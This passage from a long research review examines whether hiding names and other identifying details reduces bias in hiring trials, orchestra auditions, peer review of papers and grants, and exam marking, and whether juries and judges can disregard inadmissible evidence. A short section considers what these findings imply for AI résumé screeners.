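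Officials told the committee that they could not explain why the pass rate of the other candidates fell. The long list of deletions may have left reviewers with less evidence that anyone met the requirements. That would have lowered everyone's pass rate, so the rate for visible minorities would have held up only if redaction also removed something that had counted against them. Alternatively, the deletions may have removed more helpful information from the other candidates' applications than from those of visible minorities, for example because more of the other candidates had worked for employers that the reviewers knew. The pilot's figures fit both explanations.

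Redaction only slightly reduced the advantage of having worked for the federal government. With full applications, 54.8% of people with federal experience passed, compared with 43.2% of people without it. With the employers' names removed, the figures were 48.7% and 39.1%. Reviewers may have recognized government work from the way candidates described it, or these candidates may have met more of the criteria.

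Krause and colleagues evaluated a German trial that began in November 2010. Eight organizations volunteered, including four international companies and three public administrations. They hid names, contact details, gender, nationality, date and place of birth, disability, marital status and photographs. They also replaced the dates of each job with its length, so that recruiters could not work out an applicant's age. In two hiring processes, redaction seemed to end discrimination against women. Applicants in those two processes averaged six to eight years of work experience, and the researchers suggest that recruiters had expected the women to have children. In two others, redaction seemed to end a preference for migrants or for women. In the remaining processes, it made no clear difference.

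The German evidence is weak, however, because the organizations did not randomize. One of them reviewed 809 anonymous applications, and its results depended on the comparison group. Compared with the previous year's applicants, migrants' chances of an interview rose by about 30 percentage points and women's did not change significantly. Compared with 129 people who had applied earlier in the same year, women's chances fell by about 14 percentage points and migrants' did not change significantly. Only about 24 of the 809 applicants (roughly 3%) were migrants.

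The trial was more informative about practical matters. Blacking out details on paper took a lot of time and led to mistakes, but a standard form that never asked for those details worked well. Recruiters especially welcomed not seeing photographs, which they thought often gave a misleading first impression.

### Blind auditions

The best-known evidence for hiding identity comes from music. In the 1970s and 1980s, American orchestras began to put a screen between the musician and the jury. The economists Claudia Goldin and Cecilia Rouse studied the results in 2000. Bøg and Kranendonk summarize the study as finding that a screen raised a woman's chance of advancing by 50%, and that a screen in the preliminary round raised her chance of winning the final by 30%. Hiscox and colleagues give the effect on selection as 25 to 40%.

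These figures are less reliable than their fame suggests. Åslund and Nordström Skans note that, according to Goldin and Rouse, less skilled women applied when auditions were blind. Simply comparing success rates would therefore make screens look worse for women than they were. A fair comparison has to follow the same musicians through both kinds of audition, which leaves much less data. Goldin and Rouse acknowledged that some of their estimates had large standard errors and that one effect persistently went the other way. In 2019 the statistician Andrew Gelman, among others, argued that the data were too noisy to support the headline numbers.

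Even if the numbers are right, auditions are unusually well suited to removing information. The screen hides the musician but lets the jury hear the playing, which is most of what they need to judge. Someone reading a redacted résumé can't observe the applicant doing the job, and has to infer how well they would do it from a short history of their life.

### The direction of the original bias

The simplest explanation for the conflicting results is that redaction removes whatever bias was there before. Hiding names helps minority applicants if recruiters were marking them down and hurts them if recruiters were favouring them. The table compares the four trials that reported a gap for minority applicants at the first stage. The Gothenburg figures are adjusted for qualifications, and the Nijmegen figures are approximate.

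| Trial | Gap with names | Gap without names | Effect of redaction | Who chose to take part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gothenburg | −8.9 | −0.4 | +8.4 | District personnel offices, not the hiring managers |
| Nijmegen | −7 | −1 | +6 | Nobody; administrators assigned departments |
| Canada | −1.4 | +4.0 | +5.4 | Organizations |
| France | −2.4 | −13 | −10.7 | Firms |

The explanation that French firms favored minority candidates is circular if the only evidence for it is that these candidates did worse without names. Testing it requires separate evidence of how the recruiters behaved before names were removed.

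IZA World of Labor's *Anonymous job applications and hiring discrimination*, a review of trials in six countries, concludes that the method can reduce discrimination only where discrimination is high. In Sweden, researchers who sent employers fictitious applications had already found that applicants with Middle Eastern names faced a penalty about as large as the one in Gunnared. Most of the German organizations had measures to promote minority groups before they joined the trial. Krause and colleagues describe a randomized experiment at a European economics institute, where female candidates for postdoctoral jobs had been more likely than men to get an interview, and redaction removed that advantage. Canadian officials told the committee that, in the research abroad, anonymity helped where there was systemic discrimination and hindered where employers had policies in favor of the groups concerned.

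This account also explains how anonymising applications can help one group and hurt another in the same trial. The French recruiters may have favoured candidates of their own sex while also being lenient toward candidates from immigrant families.

### Employers who volunteer

Employers who volunteer for a trial of anonymous hiring are likely to care about discrimination already, so they probably have less bias to remove. In France, the firms that joined the trial were more likely than those that declined to interview and hire minority candidates from ordinary résumés. J-PAL's *Unintended effects of anonymous resumes* warns that a compulsory scheme might therefore have had quite different effects. The French government abandoned the policy in 2015, partly because of this trial, without testing the compulsory version that the law required.

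Redaction did better in the trials where hiring managers had no choice about using it. Nijmegen's departments could not opt out. In Gothenburg, the personnel offices volunteered but the managers who chose the interviewees did not, and 60% of these managers viewed the method negatively when surveyed afterwards. The most direct evidence comes from Helsinki, which first required anonymous hiring for certain jobs and later let managers opt in. Kanninen and Kiviholma found that managers then self-selected into it, and suggest this could explain why their results differ from some earlier ones.

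Volunteering matters because it determines which employers, with which biases, end up in the trial, not because it does any harm by itself. It can't explain all the results, since the Canadian organizations also volunteered and there the gap moved in favor of visible minorities.

### Lost context

Behaghel and colleagues' second explanation for the French result is that a name can change how a recruiter reads the rest of the résumé. Pôle Emploi removed the block of personal details at the top and left the work history below. Interruptions in employment, which were more common among minority applicants, stayed visible, as did poor presentation and mistakes in French. When participating firms could see that a candidate belonged to a minority, they gave less weight to an interrupted work history, perhaps because they knew how hard it was for such people to find work. They could not make this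 allowance when the name was removed.

The results suggest that recruiters mostly treated these residual cues simply as weaknesses. If they had reliably guessed candidates' origins from the cues, they could have kept making allowances, and redaction would have changed little.

The German organizations happened to avoid part of this problem by listing only how long each job lasted, not when it began or ended. No trial has compared the two formats, so we don't know whether this would have protected the French candidates. Hiding more information also has drawbacks. Åslund and Nordström Skans point out that an immigrant with a degree from a prestigious university and an international career will probably look worse to many employers if the form hides both. In Gothenburg, having the exact education the advertisement asked for counted for more on anonymous forms, which left out the softer evidence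 in an application letter.

In practice, it is hard to separate the effect of lost context from the effect of the original bias's direction. A firm that overlooks a résumé gap for a minority candidate is favoring that candidate in one sense and reading the résumé more accurately in another. The French data show that firms overlooked such gaps, but do not show whether they were right to do so.

### Discrimination at the interview

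Redaction usually ends at the interview, so a biased employer may discriminate later instead. People usually point to the Gothenburg trial, where anonymity helped non-Western applicants get interviews but not job offers. Postponed discrimination would produce that pattern, but the evidence for it is weak because the study contains only 167 job offers. Among interviewees, the estimated effect of anonymity on non-Western applicants' chances of an offer was −2.1 percentage points with a standard error of 10.7, so the true effect could plausibly lie anywhere from about −23 to +19 points.

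The other trials that followed applicants to the end of the hiring process do not fit this account well. In Helsinki, more applicants with foreign names were hired. In Nijmegen, minority and majority applicants had similar chances of a job offer even when recruiters saw their names from the start, so there was little discrimination in offers for anonymisation to postpone. Bøg and Kranendonk think that recruiters there may have held minority applicants to a higher standard when inviting them and then favored the few who met it, though their estimate of this preference is not statistically significant. In France, the hiring gap widened along with the interview gap, although firms well disposed toward minority candidates could have made up for the lost interviews by favoring those who still got one. The Australian, Canadian and German trials measured only the first stage.

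### What carries over to an AI screener

The effect of redaction on a language model's decisions also depends on the direction of the original bias. In the setting Karvonen and Marks studied, models favored Black and female candidates, so redaction would probably lower those candidates' interview rates, as it did for women in the Australian trial. An employer who expects redaction to increase diversity could be disappointed even if it works perfectly.

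An employer can check the effect of redaction in advance far more easily with a model than with people. Canada needed 54 reviewers and almost $200,000 to compare full and redacted applications. A company can give the two versions of each résumé to separate copies of the same model, so that neither sees both, and see which decisions change.

The effect of lost context on a model is harder to predict. French recruiters seem to have made allowances for a gap in work history when the name suggested an immigrant background, but a model might ignore the gap, penalize it regardless of the name, or make a larger allowance than any recruiter would. Whiting out names worked in Nijmegen, but the same deletions might not work on a model, because models may be better or worse than people at inferring race or gender from what remains.

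All of Nijmegen's recruiters knew about the experiment, including those who still saw names. Bøg and Kranendonk note that this may have made them try harder to treat applicants equally, but the gap was still large among the recruiters who saw names. This is weak but relevant evidence about telling people to ignore information, since knowing that the employer wanted equal treatment was not enough to produce it.

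When a model only draws up the shortlist, the interview stage is almost the same as in these trials. Interviewers will see and hear most of what the software removed, and an audit of the model's decisions would not detect any bias in theirs. To find out whether redaction changes who gets the job, an employer has to record offers as well as interviews, and it needs far more than Gothenburg's 167.

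## Blind review of research and blind marking of students

Peer review, in which academics judge one another's papers or grant proposals, allows cleaner tests than most hiring trials because an editor can send the same paper to many reviewers and change only the name on it. In single-blind review, reviewers know who wrote the work, but authors don't know who reviewed it. In double-blind review, neither side knows who the other is. Double-blind review is a form of input redaction, and authors usually do the redacting.

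Most of these experiments concern an author's prestige, which is not a protected attribute. The evidence that reviewers favor famous names is much stronger than the evidence that they favor men or white people, though in practice prestige overlaps with gender and race.

### Famous names

For *Nobel and novice* (2022), Huber, Inoua and colleagues used a finance paper that two of them, Vernon Smith and Sabiou Inoua, had written together. Smith won the Nobel memorial prize in economics in 2002 and had about 54,000 citations, while Inoua, an early-career researcher at the same university, had 42. A journal editor invited about 3,300 researchers to review the paper, and those who agreed saw Smith's name alone, Inoua's name alone or no name. No draft was online, so reviewers could not look up the authors. The table gives the recommendations of the reviewers whose invitation mentioned no author.

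| Name on the paper | Reports | Reject | Major revision | Minor revision | Accept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smith | 102 | 22.5% | 18.6% | 38.2% | 20.6% |
| None | 110 | 48.2% | 28.2% | 21.8% | 1.8% |
| Inoua | 101 | 65.3% | 24.8% | 7.9% | 2.0% |

Compared with the blinded version, which had no name, Smith's name lowered the rejection rate by about 26 percentage points and Inoua's raised it by about 17.

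Anonymity would help someone like Inoua less than these figures suggest. In two further groups, the invitation named the author. Of the people who replied, 38.5% agreed to review a paper by Smith and 28.5% a paper by Inoua. Those who agreed knowing that Inoua was the author judged the paper less harshly than those who found out later. Once Huber and colleagues accounted for this self-selection, anonymity no longer made a statistically significant difference for Inoua, but Smith still did much worse without his name. In ordinary reviewing, blinding may therefore do more to remove a famous author's advantage than to help an unknown author.

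The experiment used only one paper and one pair of names. The two names may also suggest different ethnic backgrounds, so prestige may not fully explain the gap between them.

Prestige seems to matter for ordinary papers too, though less. Tomkins, Zhang and Heavlin (2017), in *Single versus Double Blind Reviewing at WSDM 2017*, ran an experiment at a computer science conference with 500 submissions. They randomly split the reviewers into two pools, only one of which could see authors' names and affiliations, and assigned each paper to two reviewers from each pool. They then tested whether reviewers who saw the names were more likely to recommend a paper than its blind scores would predict. The last column of the table applies their results to a paper that would otherwise have a 25% chance of a favorable review.

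| Feature of the paper | Odds multiplied by | Chance of a favorable review |
|---|---|---|
| Author at Google, Microsoft, Yahoo or Facebook | 2.10 | 41% |
| Famous author | 1.63 | 35% |
| Author at a top-50 university | 1.58 | 35% |
| At least one female author | 0.78 (not significant) | 21% |

These multipliers may be too high. Two blind reviewers of the same paper agreed only weakly (a correlation of 0.38), so their scores are a rough measure of its quality. If famous authors really do write better papers, the blind scores will miss part of the difference and it will show up in the statistical model as an effect of fame, much as a model without race puts extra weight on a postcode. Huber's experiment avoids this problem because everyone reviewed the same paper. Reviewers at the conference could also bid for papers, and those who saw names bid for 22% fewer and favored those from top universities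 and companies. The two groups may therefore have differed in how interested they were in a particular paper.

Reviewers disagree so much that small studies of prestige are hard to interpret. Tomkins and colleagues describe a 1982 study in which two psychologists resubmitted 12 papers to the prestigious journals that had already published them, using invented names and obscure, invented institutions. The journals detected three. Reviewers rejected eight of the other nine, often citing serious flaws in method. But when a machine learning conference sent some papers through two parallel reviews, the results implied that a second committee would accept only 38 to 64% of the papers that the first had accepted. Some of the eight rejected papers would probably have failed a second review even under their real authors' names.

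The economist Rebecca Blank ran a larger test at the *American Economic Review*, randomly assigning 1,498 papers to single-blind or double-blind review. *Double-Anonymous Review for Robotics* (2024) reports that blinding lowered acceptance rates by 7.5% for authors at institutions ranked 6 to 20 and by 4.9% for those ranked 21 to 50, but made little difference for those at the top five or below 50. Not every study finds such effects; one example is *Weak evidence of country- and institution-related status bias in the peer review of abstracts*.

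An author's strong record is some evidence that the next paper is good, and reviewers who use it may judge more accurately, as Tomkins and colleagues acknowledge. However, *Does double-blind peer review reduce bias?* (2021) found signs of the opposite in 5,027 submissions to ICLR, a leading machine learning conference that switched from single-blind to double-blind review in 2018. After the switch, the most prestigious authors' scores fell, and rejected papers went on to gain fewer citations than those rejected before it, which suggests that blind reviewers were better at spotting weak papers. But this compares different years, and other things about the conference may have changed.

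### Race and sex

The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds medical research, tested whether redaction would narrow the gap between Black and white applicants. Between 2000 and 2006, a Black scientist's chance of funding had been 55% of a white scientist's. In *An experimental test of the effects of redacting grant applicant identifiers*, Nakamura, Mann and colleagues (2021) used 1,200 real applications that NIH had already reviewed: 400 from Black scientists, 400 from white scientists with similar original scores and characteristics, and 400 from white scientists chosen at random. Six new reviewers scored each application from 1 (best) to 9 (worst). Three of them, chosen at random, read the full version, and the other three read a version without the applicant's name or institution.

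| Applicants | Full application | Redacted application | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 4.13 | 4.17 | 0.04 worse |
| White, matched | 3.89 | 4.05 | 0.16 worse |
| White, random | 3.76 | 4.01 | 0.25 worse |

Redaction roughly halved the gap by lowering white applicants' scores rather than raising Black applicants' scores. The main test, which the researchers had specified in advance, used the matched groups and was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.17), but a secondary test with the random group was. The study was too small to settle the matter because the researchers had planned for an effect about twice as large as they observed in the matched groups.

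Nakamura and colleagues offer two explanations for the white applicants' lower scores. Reviewers may have been giving well-known scientists and institutions more credit than their proposals deserved, a halo effect that redaction removed. Or redaction may have removed context that the proposals depended on, because the applicants had written for readers who would know who they were. A leader in some technique, for example, may have relied on her name instead of describing the method in detail. If lost context is the reason, the effect should fade once applicants learn to write for blind reviewers.

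The study found little sign that reviewers were marking applicants down for being Black. Redaction reduced the share of reviews that correctly identified a Black applicant as Black from 58% to 28%, yet Black applicants' scores hardly changed. But this evidence is weaker than it looks. Redaction may also have removed useful detail from every application, which could have hidden a small gain from concealing race, as may have happened in the Canadian hiring trial. The reviewers also knew they were in a study of anonymization, and some may have tried to avoid looking prejudiced.

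Another experiment tested race and sex more directly by changing the investigators' names on real grant proposals. Williams reports in *Study Finds No Race or Gender Bias in Grant Peer Review* that this made no meaningful difference to how reviewers ranked the proposals. Together, the two experiments suggest that much of the racial gap in grant scores comes from reputation, institutions and earlier disadvantage rather than from reviewers' reactions to race itself. Removing an institution's name may therefore narrow the gap more than removing an explicit statement of race.

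The evidence on sex is mixed. The penalty for female authors in Tomkins and colleagues' experiment could be due to chance, since the data are consistent with anything from a 45% reduction in the odds to an 11% increase. The penalty became statistically significant when they combined their result with those of earlier studies, but some of those studies only compared a journal before and after a change, which can mislead. For example, *Behavioral Ecology* published more papers with female first authors after it adopted double-blind review in 2001, but critics pointed out that the same rise had occurred at similar journals that hadn't changed anything.

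What reviewers judge may also matter. In 2014, Canada's health research agency split its grants into two programs, one focused on the proposed science and the other on the scientist. *Dual-anonymization Yields Promising Results for Reducing Gender Bias* (Johnson and Kirk, 2020) reports that in nearly 24,000 applications, women did as well as men in the first program and worse in the second. Applicants chose their program, so different kinds of women and men may have applied to each.

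### The Hubble telescope

Astronomers compete for time on the Hubble Space Telescope in annual rounds called cycles. Reid (2014), in *Gender-based Systematics in HST Proposal Selection*, found that proposals led by men had a higher success rate in each of 11 consecutive cycles. The gap in any single cycle could have been chance, but its consistency suggested a systematic effect.

The institute that selects the proposals responded by hiding names in stages:

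1. In cycles 22 and 23, it took the lead scientist's name off the front page.
2. In cycle 24, it replaced first names with initials.
3. In cycle 25, it listed the whole team alphabetically without identifying the leader.
4. In cycle 26, in 2018, it removed all names and told applicants to write in a way that concealed who they were.

The first three steps had no significant effect on the results, according to *STScI Dual-Anonymous Peer Reviews*, a presentation by the institute's director (Sembach, 2021). In cycles 24 and 25, reviewers' preliminary grades showed no systematic difference between men's and women's proposals, but the final decisions still favored men. Observers at the cycle 25 meetings found that panels discussed the team's qualifications, previous work or citations in about 60% of the conversations about proposals, which may explain why the final decisions differed from the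 preliminary grades.

When the institute moved to full anonymity, it therefore also told reviewers what to discuss and assigned observers, called levelers, to each panel to enforce those instructions. Levelers can stop a discussion that strays from the science to the scientists. Reviewers see a summary of the team's expertise only after they have ranked the proposals, and can then say only whether the team is qualified. By February 2021, no panel had called a team unqualified. The institute introduced all these measures together, so we can't tell from its results how much the redaction achieved by itself.

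Sembach reports that men's average lead in success rates fell from 5 percentage points before full anonymity to 1 point in the three cycles after it. Johnson and Kirk analyzed 15,545 applications and found that women's success rate rose significantly after the changes. However, they counted the four partly anonymous cycles as anonymous, and their data included only one fully anonymous cycle. In that cycle, 12 of women's 138 proposals succeeded (8.7%), compared with 28 of men's 351 (8.0%), according to Mother Jones' *What Happens When You Double Blind Astronomers?* (2018). If one of those places had gone to a man instead of a woman, men would again have had the higher success rate.

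Later cycles look less impressive. *ESA Science Programme Missions* (2024) gives success rates of 25.1% for men and 22.2% for women in cycles 22 to 25, and 16.2% and 14.8% in cycles 26 to 29. The gap halved from 2.9 points to 1.4, but both rates fell, so women's success rate rose only from 88% to 91% of men's. The same study found similar outcomes at XMM-Newton, a European X-ray telescope that did not hide names, and found no strong case for introducing anonymity there. *Picture an Astronomer* (2025) reports that changes from cycle to cycle were not statistically significant at ALMA, a radio observatory in Chile that did adopt anonymous review.

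Newcomers to Hubble seem to have gained far more than women did. Scientists who had never led a Hubble project led between 2 and 13% of the accepted proposals in cycles 19 to 25, and 15%, 28% and 33% in the first three fully anonymous cycles. More newcomers may have applied once they heard about the change, but the pattern fits the other evidence that blinding mainly weakens the effect of reputation. *Does single blind peer review hinder newcomers?* similarly found that, among 71 computer science conferences, newcomers' papers were underrepresented at those where reviewers saw authors' names.

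### How often reviewers guess

A common objection to blind review is that experts recognize one another's work anyway. Le Goues, Brun and colleagues (2017), in *Effectiveness of Anonymization in Double-Blind Review*, asked reviewers at three software conferences to name an author if they thought they knew one.

| | ASE | OOPSLA | PLDI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews with a correct guess | 10% | 26% | 19% |
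| Share of reviewers' guesses that were correct | 72% | 85% | 74% |
| Papers with at least one correct guess | 25% | 50% | 44% |
| Acceptance rate, no guesses | 21.2% | 20.7% | 6.8% |
| Acceptance rate, at least one correct guess | 22.0% | 31.6% | 22.3% |
| Acceptance rate, only wrong guesses | 23.0% | 25.0% | 25.0% |

Most reviewers did not know whose paper they were reviewing, but each paper had at least three reviewers, so the chance that at least one of them knew was much higher than the chance for any single reviewer. Self-described experts guessed more often than other reviewers but were generally no more likely to be right. At ASE, reviewers most often guessed from the paper's topic, which redaction cannot remove. Others recognized a dataset or piece of software, or had read an earlier draft.

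At OOPSLA and PLDI, papers with a correct guess about authorship were more likely to be accepted than papers with no guesses. Favoritism toward authors recognized from remaining clues may not explain this, because at PLDI, papers with only wrong guesses did just as well, and a wrong guess can't help an author through her own reputation. Le Goues and colleagues suggest that reviewers were more inclined to attribute a paper to somebody they knew if they liked it. Alternatively, reviewers may have given the paper the credit due to whichever well-known person they had in mind.

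The NIH experiment is a better test of whether correct guesses undo the effect of redaction. Reviewers correctly named the applicant or research group in 22% of the redacted reviews. When Nakamura and colleagues excluded those reviews, their estimates hardly changed.

Race was harder to recover from redacted applications than it appears from overall accuracy. Reviewers guessed the applicant's race correctly about 70% of the time, but always guessing "white" would have been correct for two thirds of the applications. Reviewers recognized 28% of Black applicants as Black and mistook 2% of white applicants for Black. Of their 384 guesses that an applicant was Black, 336 were correct. In the agency's real applicant pool, which was only 2.3% Black in 2020, the same error rates would make about three quarters of such guesses wrong.

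Redaction on this scale takes a lot of staff time. Staff spent two to eight hours redacting each NIH application and another two to four checking it. The agency receives about 55,000 research grant applications a year (Taffe, 2021, *Blinding peer review*), so redacting and checking them all would take at least 220,000 hours. Asking applicants to anonymize their own work takes much less staff time, and most seem able to do it. In 2025, the Hubble institute rejected only 5 of 833 submissions for breaking its anonymity rules (STScI, 2025, *HST Cycle 33*). Its standard is modest, however. The aim is to leave the team's identity ambiguous, not to eliminate every clue, according to a reviewer briefing (Watkins, 2024, *HST Cycle 32*).

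Papers posted online before review are a bigger problem, since a search for the title can reveal the author. The American Economic Association dropped double-blind review in 2011, partly for this reason. The machine learning conference NIPS kept it but asked reviewers "not to actively look for such submissions", so its redaction now depends on reviewers following an instruction.

Software can also identify authors. Tomkins and colleagues cite a 2003 study in which a program identified 40 to 50% of authors automatically, and 80% of those with at least 100 earlier papers. In *Large Language Models Threaten Double-blind Review* (2026), a language model that saw only titles and abstracts kept the true author on its list of candidates in 84.1% of cases, while people did so in 22.0%. The model's figure comes from a fairly easy version of the task, in which the other candidates worked in unrelated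 fields, so the two figures may not be directly comparable. Keeping the true author on a list is also easier than picking out that one person.

### Anonymous marking

Anonymous marking can affect only the part of a gap between groups that comes from the marker, because the students have already finished the work. *A large-scale examination of the effectiveness of anonymous marking* (Hinton and Higson, 2017) uses the records of 30,674 students at a British university that introduced anonymous marking for written exams and coursework in 2005. It compares students who left before the change with students who arrived after it. Oral exams are included as a comparison, because an examiner can't avoid seeing the student. The table shows the gaps in average marks, in percentage points, before and after the change.

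| Gap | Written exams | Coursework | Oral exams |
|---|---|---|---|
| White students ahead of Black students | 6.6 → 5.3 | 4.1 → 2.3 | 7.0 → 2.5 |
| White students ahead of Asian students | 4.6 → 2.6 | 2.9 → 2.4 | 1.7 → 2.1 |
| Women ahead of men | 4.7 → 3.2 | 3.3 → 1.6 | 2.7 → 2.0 |

Every gap narrowed in written work, which was marked anonymously, but anonymity may not be the reason. The gap between white and Black students narrowed most in oral exams, which were not anonymous. The other two comparisons give more support to anonymous marking, since the gap between white and Asian students narrowed in written exams and widened slightly in oral ones, and the gap between women and men narrowed more in written work. Hinton and Higson conclude that the effect of anonymous marking was negligible.

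Oral exams may not be a perfect comparison. Better teaching could have narrowed the gaps everywhere, but so could the policy, by making examiners more aware of their own biases. Hinton and Higson suggest that training markers to recognize bias might be cheaper than anonymity, though they did not test this.

Economists including Victor Lavy (2008), Björn Tyrefors Hinnerich and colleagues (2011) and Camille Terrier (2020) have also looked for bias by comparing each pupil's mark from a blind examiner with the mark from the pupil's own teacher. If teachers are more generous to girls than the blind examiners are, the difference could come from bias, but it could also come from what teachers know about their pupils' homework, contributions in class and progress over the year.

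Suppose that girls and boys both average 60 on a blind exam, while girls average 70 for classroom work and boys 60. A teacher who gives the two equal weight will award girls 65 and boys 60 on average, without any bias at all. In general,

- difference between groups in (teacher's mark − blind mark) = bias + difference in whatever else the teacher takes into account

This formula cancels out general leniency if it is the same for both groups, but not the effect of better classroom work by one group. The blind mark is also not necessarily the right one, since some pupils do worse under exam pressure than their usual work would predict.

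A fairer comparison has two markers grade the same script, one who sees the name and one who doesn't. Even then, a teacher who recognizes a pupil may give credit for an unclear answer because she knows the pupil understands the material. That is favoritism if the exam is supposed to reward only what is on the page, but if it is supposed to measure what the pupil knows, the teacher's mark may be more accurate.

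## People told to disregard what they know

The experiments on hiring, peer review and marking all tested removing information. Most of the evidence on telling people to ignore information comes from research on courts, where a witness may blurt out something that the rules forbid the jury to use. The jurors have already heard it, so the judge can only tell them to ignore it.

Psychologists test whether people can disregard what they know by having mock jurors read or hear about an invented trial. One group never learns the fact that jurors are not supposed to use, a second learns it with no instruction to ignore it, and a third learns it and then hears the judge say to disregard it. If the instruction works, the third group should reach the same verdicts as the first, which serves as a blinded baseline.

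*The Impact on Juror Verdicts of Judicial Instruction to Disregard Inadmissible Evidence* (Steblay, Hosch and colleagues, 2006) combined 48 studies with 8,474 participants. Inadmissible evidence shifted verdicts toward the side it favored, and instructions to disregard it did not eliminate the shift. Temple Law School's *Pay No Attention to the Man Behind the Curtain* quotes a passage describing the remaining effect as "small" but "quite robust". When the evidence favored the prosecution, instructions worked less well if the judge gave no reason for excluding it or said it was obtained illegally.

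*Can Judges Ignore Inadmissible Information?* (Wistrich, Guthrie and Rachlinski, 2005) describes two experiments that show how much the reason for disregarding information can matter. In one, Saul Kassin and Samuel Sommers gave students a summary of a weak murder case in which the forbidden evidence was an incriminating phone call. In the other, Jonathan Golding and Jerry Hauselt had an accomplice tell participants unflattering gossip about a teaching assistant, whom the participants later rated for niceness from 1 to 10.

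| What participants experienced | Voted guilty | Niceness rating |
|---|---|---|
| Never heard the information | 24% | 9.33 |
| Heard it, with no instruction to ignore it | 79% | 6.58 |
| Told to ignore it because the police had no warrant, or because the accomplice shouldn't have gossiped | 55% | 6.71 |
| Told to ignore it because the tape was inaudible, or because the gossip was about someone else | 24% | 8.09 |

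Telling people that the police had no warrant removed 44% of the phone call's effect, and telling them that the tape was inaudible removed all of it. For the gossip, the corresponding figures were 5% and 55%. But someone who learns that a tape is inaudible no longer has any evidence to ignore, which is easier than disregarding a fact she still believes. An employer can't tell a recruiter that her information about an applicant's gender is wrong, but it can say that gender has no bearing on the job, which might persuade her more than a reference to the law.

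Results vary widely between studies. In a 1995 experiment by Kerri Pickel, an instruction to disregard evidence was less effective when mock jurors were given a legal explanation for it. In *Jurors' Responses to Unusual Inadmissible Evidence* (2009), mock jurors ignored neutral evidence but not unusual evidence. In an early study of a car accident, the instruction seemed to backfire. Mock juries awarded an average of $33,000 when they heard that the defendant had no insurance, $37,000 when they heard that he had it, and $46,000 when they heard that he had it and the judge told them to disregard it. The study had only 30 juries, so this increase could be chance.

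### Three reasons an instruction might fail

People told to disregard a fact may fail because they can't remove its influence, don't want to, or don't know how large that influence is. Each explanation implies that the instruction will have a different effect.

| Explanation | Expected effect of an instruction | What should help |
|---|---|---|
| People can't remove the influence | Bias remains even in people who accept the rule and try to follow it | Keeping the fact from them |
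| People don't want to | Those who accept the rule comply, while others use the fact anyway | A reason they accept, or an incentive |
| People don't know its size | They adjust their decision, but by too little or too much | A measurement of their own bias |

People may be unable to remove a fact's influence because the fact has already changed how they understood everything else. In one experiment, Solomon Asch described a person as "intelligent, industrious, impulsive, critical, stubborn, envious", or with the same words in reverse order. People who heard "intelligent" first tended to view impulsiveness favorably, while people who heard "envious" first viewed it unfavorably. Telling someone afterwards to ignore "intelligent" would not necessarily change how they had understood "impulsive". An applicant's name usually comes at the top of a résumé, so it could similarly affect how people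 read everything below it.

Jurors may be unwilling to disregard inadmissible evidence because it is often good evidence. A juror who hears a convincing confession may feel that convicting is right, even if the rules forbid her from considering the confession. She may also resent the judge's attempt to restrict her thinking and so pay more attention to the evidence, a response psychologists call reactance. Sandberg, Neal and O'Hara (2024), in *Can Jurors Disregard Inadmissible Evidence*, tested four additions to the usual instruction, including a substantive reason for disregarding the evidence and a commitment from jurors to do so. Together, the additions lowered convictions, which suggests that motivation explains part of the problem.

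Recruiters may be more willing than jurors to follow an instruction, because many of them already agree that race shouldn't count. But some may believe race predicts performance, and others may want to favor a disadvantaged group, as some of the Australian reviewers apparently did.

The theory of instructed disregard predicts that some people will over-correct if they don't know how large the influence is. Some mock jurors who heard inadmissible evidence and were told to ignore it did over-correct, treating the defendant more favorably than people who had never heard the evidence. In a 2001 study by Sommers and Kassin, people who like to think hard were especially prone to this. An employer therefore can't assume that its most conscientious recruiters will correct by the right amount.

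### Judges

Judges should be better than jurors at disregarding evidence, since they know why the rules exist and apply them regularly. Wistrich and colleagues tested 265 judges at five professional conferences. Each judge decided several invented cases. In each case, some judges read only the admissible facts, while others also read inadmissible information. The materials either reminded the judges of the rule or asked them to decide whether to exclude the information. Where judges had that choice, the last column of the table covers only those who excluded it.

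| Inadmissible information | Decision | Without it | With it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Injured man's demand for $175,000 in settlement talks | Average damages | $1,396,000 | $612,000 |
| The same man's demand for $10 million | Average damages | $808,000 | $2,210,000 |
| Plaintiff's private admission to his lawyer | Ruled for plaintiff | 56% | 29% |
| Sexual history of an alleged rape victim | Convicted | 49% | 20% |
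| Plaintiff's old fraud convictions | Average damages | $778,000 | $685,000 |
| Facts the prosecution had promised not to use | Average sentence | 78 months | 86 months |
| Drugs and a gun found in a car search | Found the search justified | 24% | 28% |
| Confession after police refused a request for a lawyer | Convicted | 18% | 21% |

The judges failed to disregard the first five kinds of information, counting the two settlement demands as one. The evidence is weakest for the fraud convictions, where the difference was only marginally significant, and for the sentencing case, which compared a group of just 12 judges with a group of 13.

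The large effects remain when the comparison includes the judges who admitted the evidence. Leaving them out could have distorted the results, because they may have differed from the judges who excluded it. Of all the judges who read about the alleged victim's sexual history, 17% convicted, and of all those who read the private admission, 28% ruled for the plaintiff.

The judges seem to have disregarded the results of the search and the confession, since neither difference was statistically significant. But the search experiment had only about a 20% chance of detecting a true difference of 10 percentage points, so a moderate bias could have gone unnoticed.

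The confession result is still impressive, because the confession contained details that only the robber would have known, yet about four fifths of the judges who excluded it acquitted the defendant. Wistrich and colleagues suggest that judges may have demanded stronger proof to compensate for what they knew. If so, they offset the confession's influence instead of removing it, and happened to correct by about the right amount. Alternatively, judges may take more care over decisions that a higher court is likely to review. That would fit the overall pattern, but the study did not test it.

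Some judges might have been able to ignore the evidence but chosen to do what they thought was just. That could explain why they ruled against a plaintiff who had privately admitted that he had no case. It doesn't explain the effect of the settlement demands well. It's hard to see why a judge would think it just to give an injured man less because he had asked for $175,000 and more because he had asked for $10 million. People's estimates tend to move toward a number they have just seen, an effect called anchoring, and the judges probably didn't realize how much the demands had changed their estimates.

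Some judges wrote on the questionnaire that they would withdraw from the case involving the private admission. Wistrich and colleagues similarly recommend having one judge oversee settlement talks and another decide the case. This amounts to input redaction, because the judge who decides never learns what the parties demanded.

### Knowing how things turned out

People who know how something turned out tend to overestimate how predictable it was, which psychologists call hindsight bias. *Looking Backward and Forward on Hindsight Bias* (Bernstein et al., 2016) credits Baruch Fischhoff with the first experimental study of it. Hindsight bias is useful for testing whether people can disregard what they know when told to, because researchers can ask people who know an outcome to estimate what they would have thought without knowing it, then compare their answers with those of people who really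 don't know.

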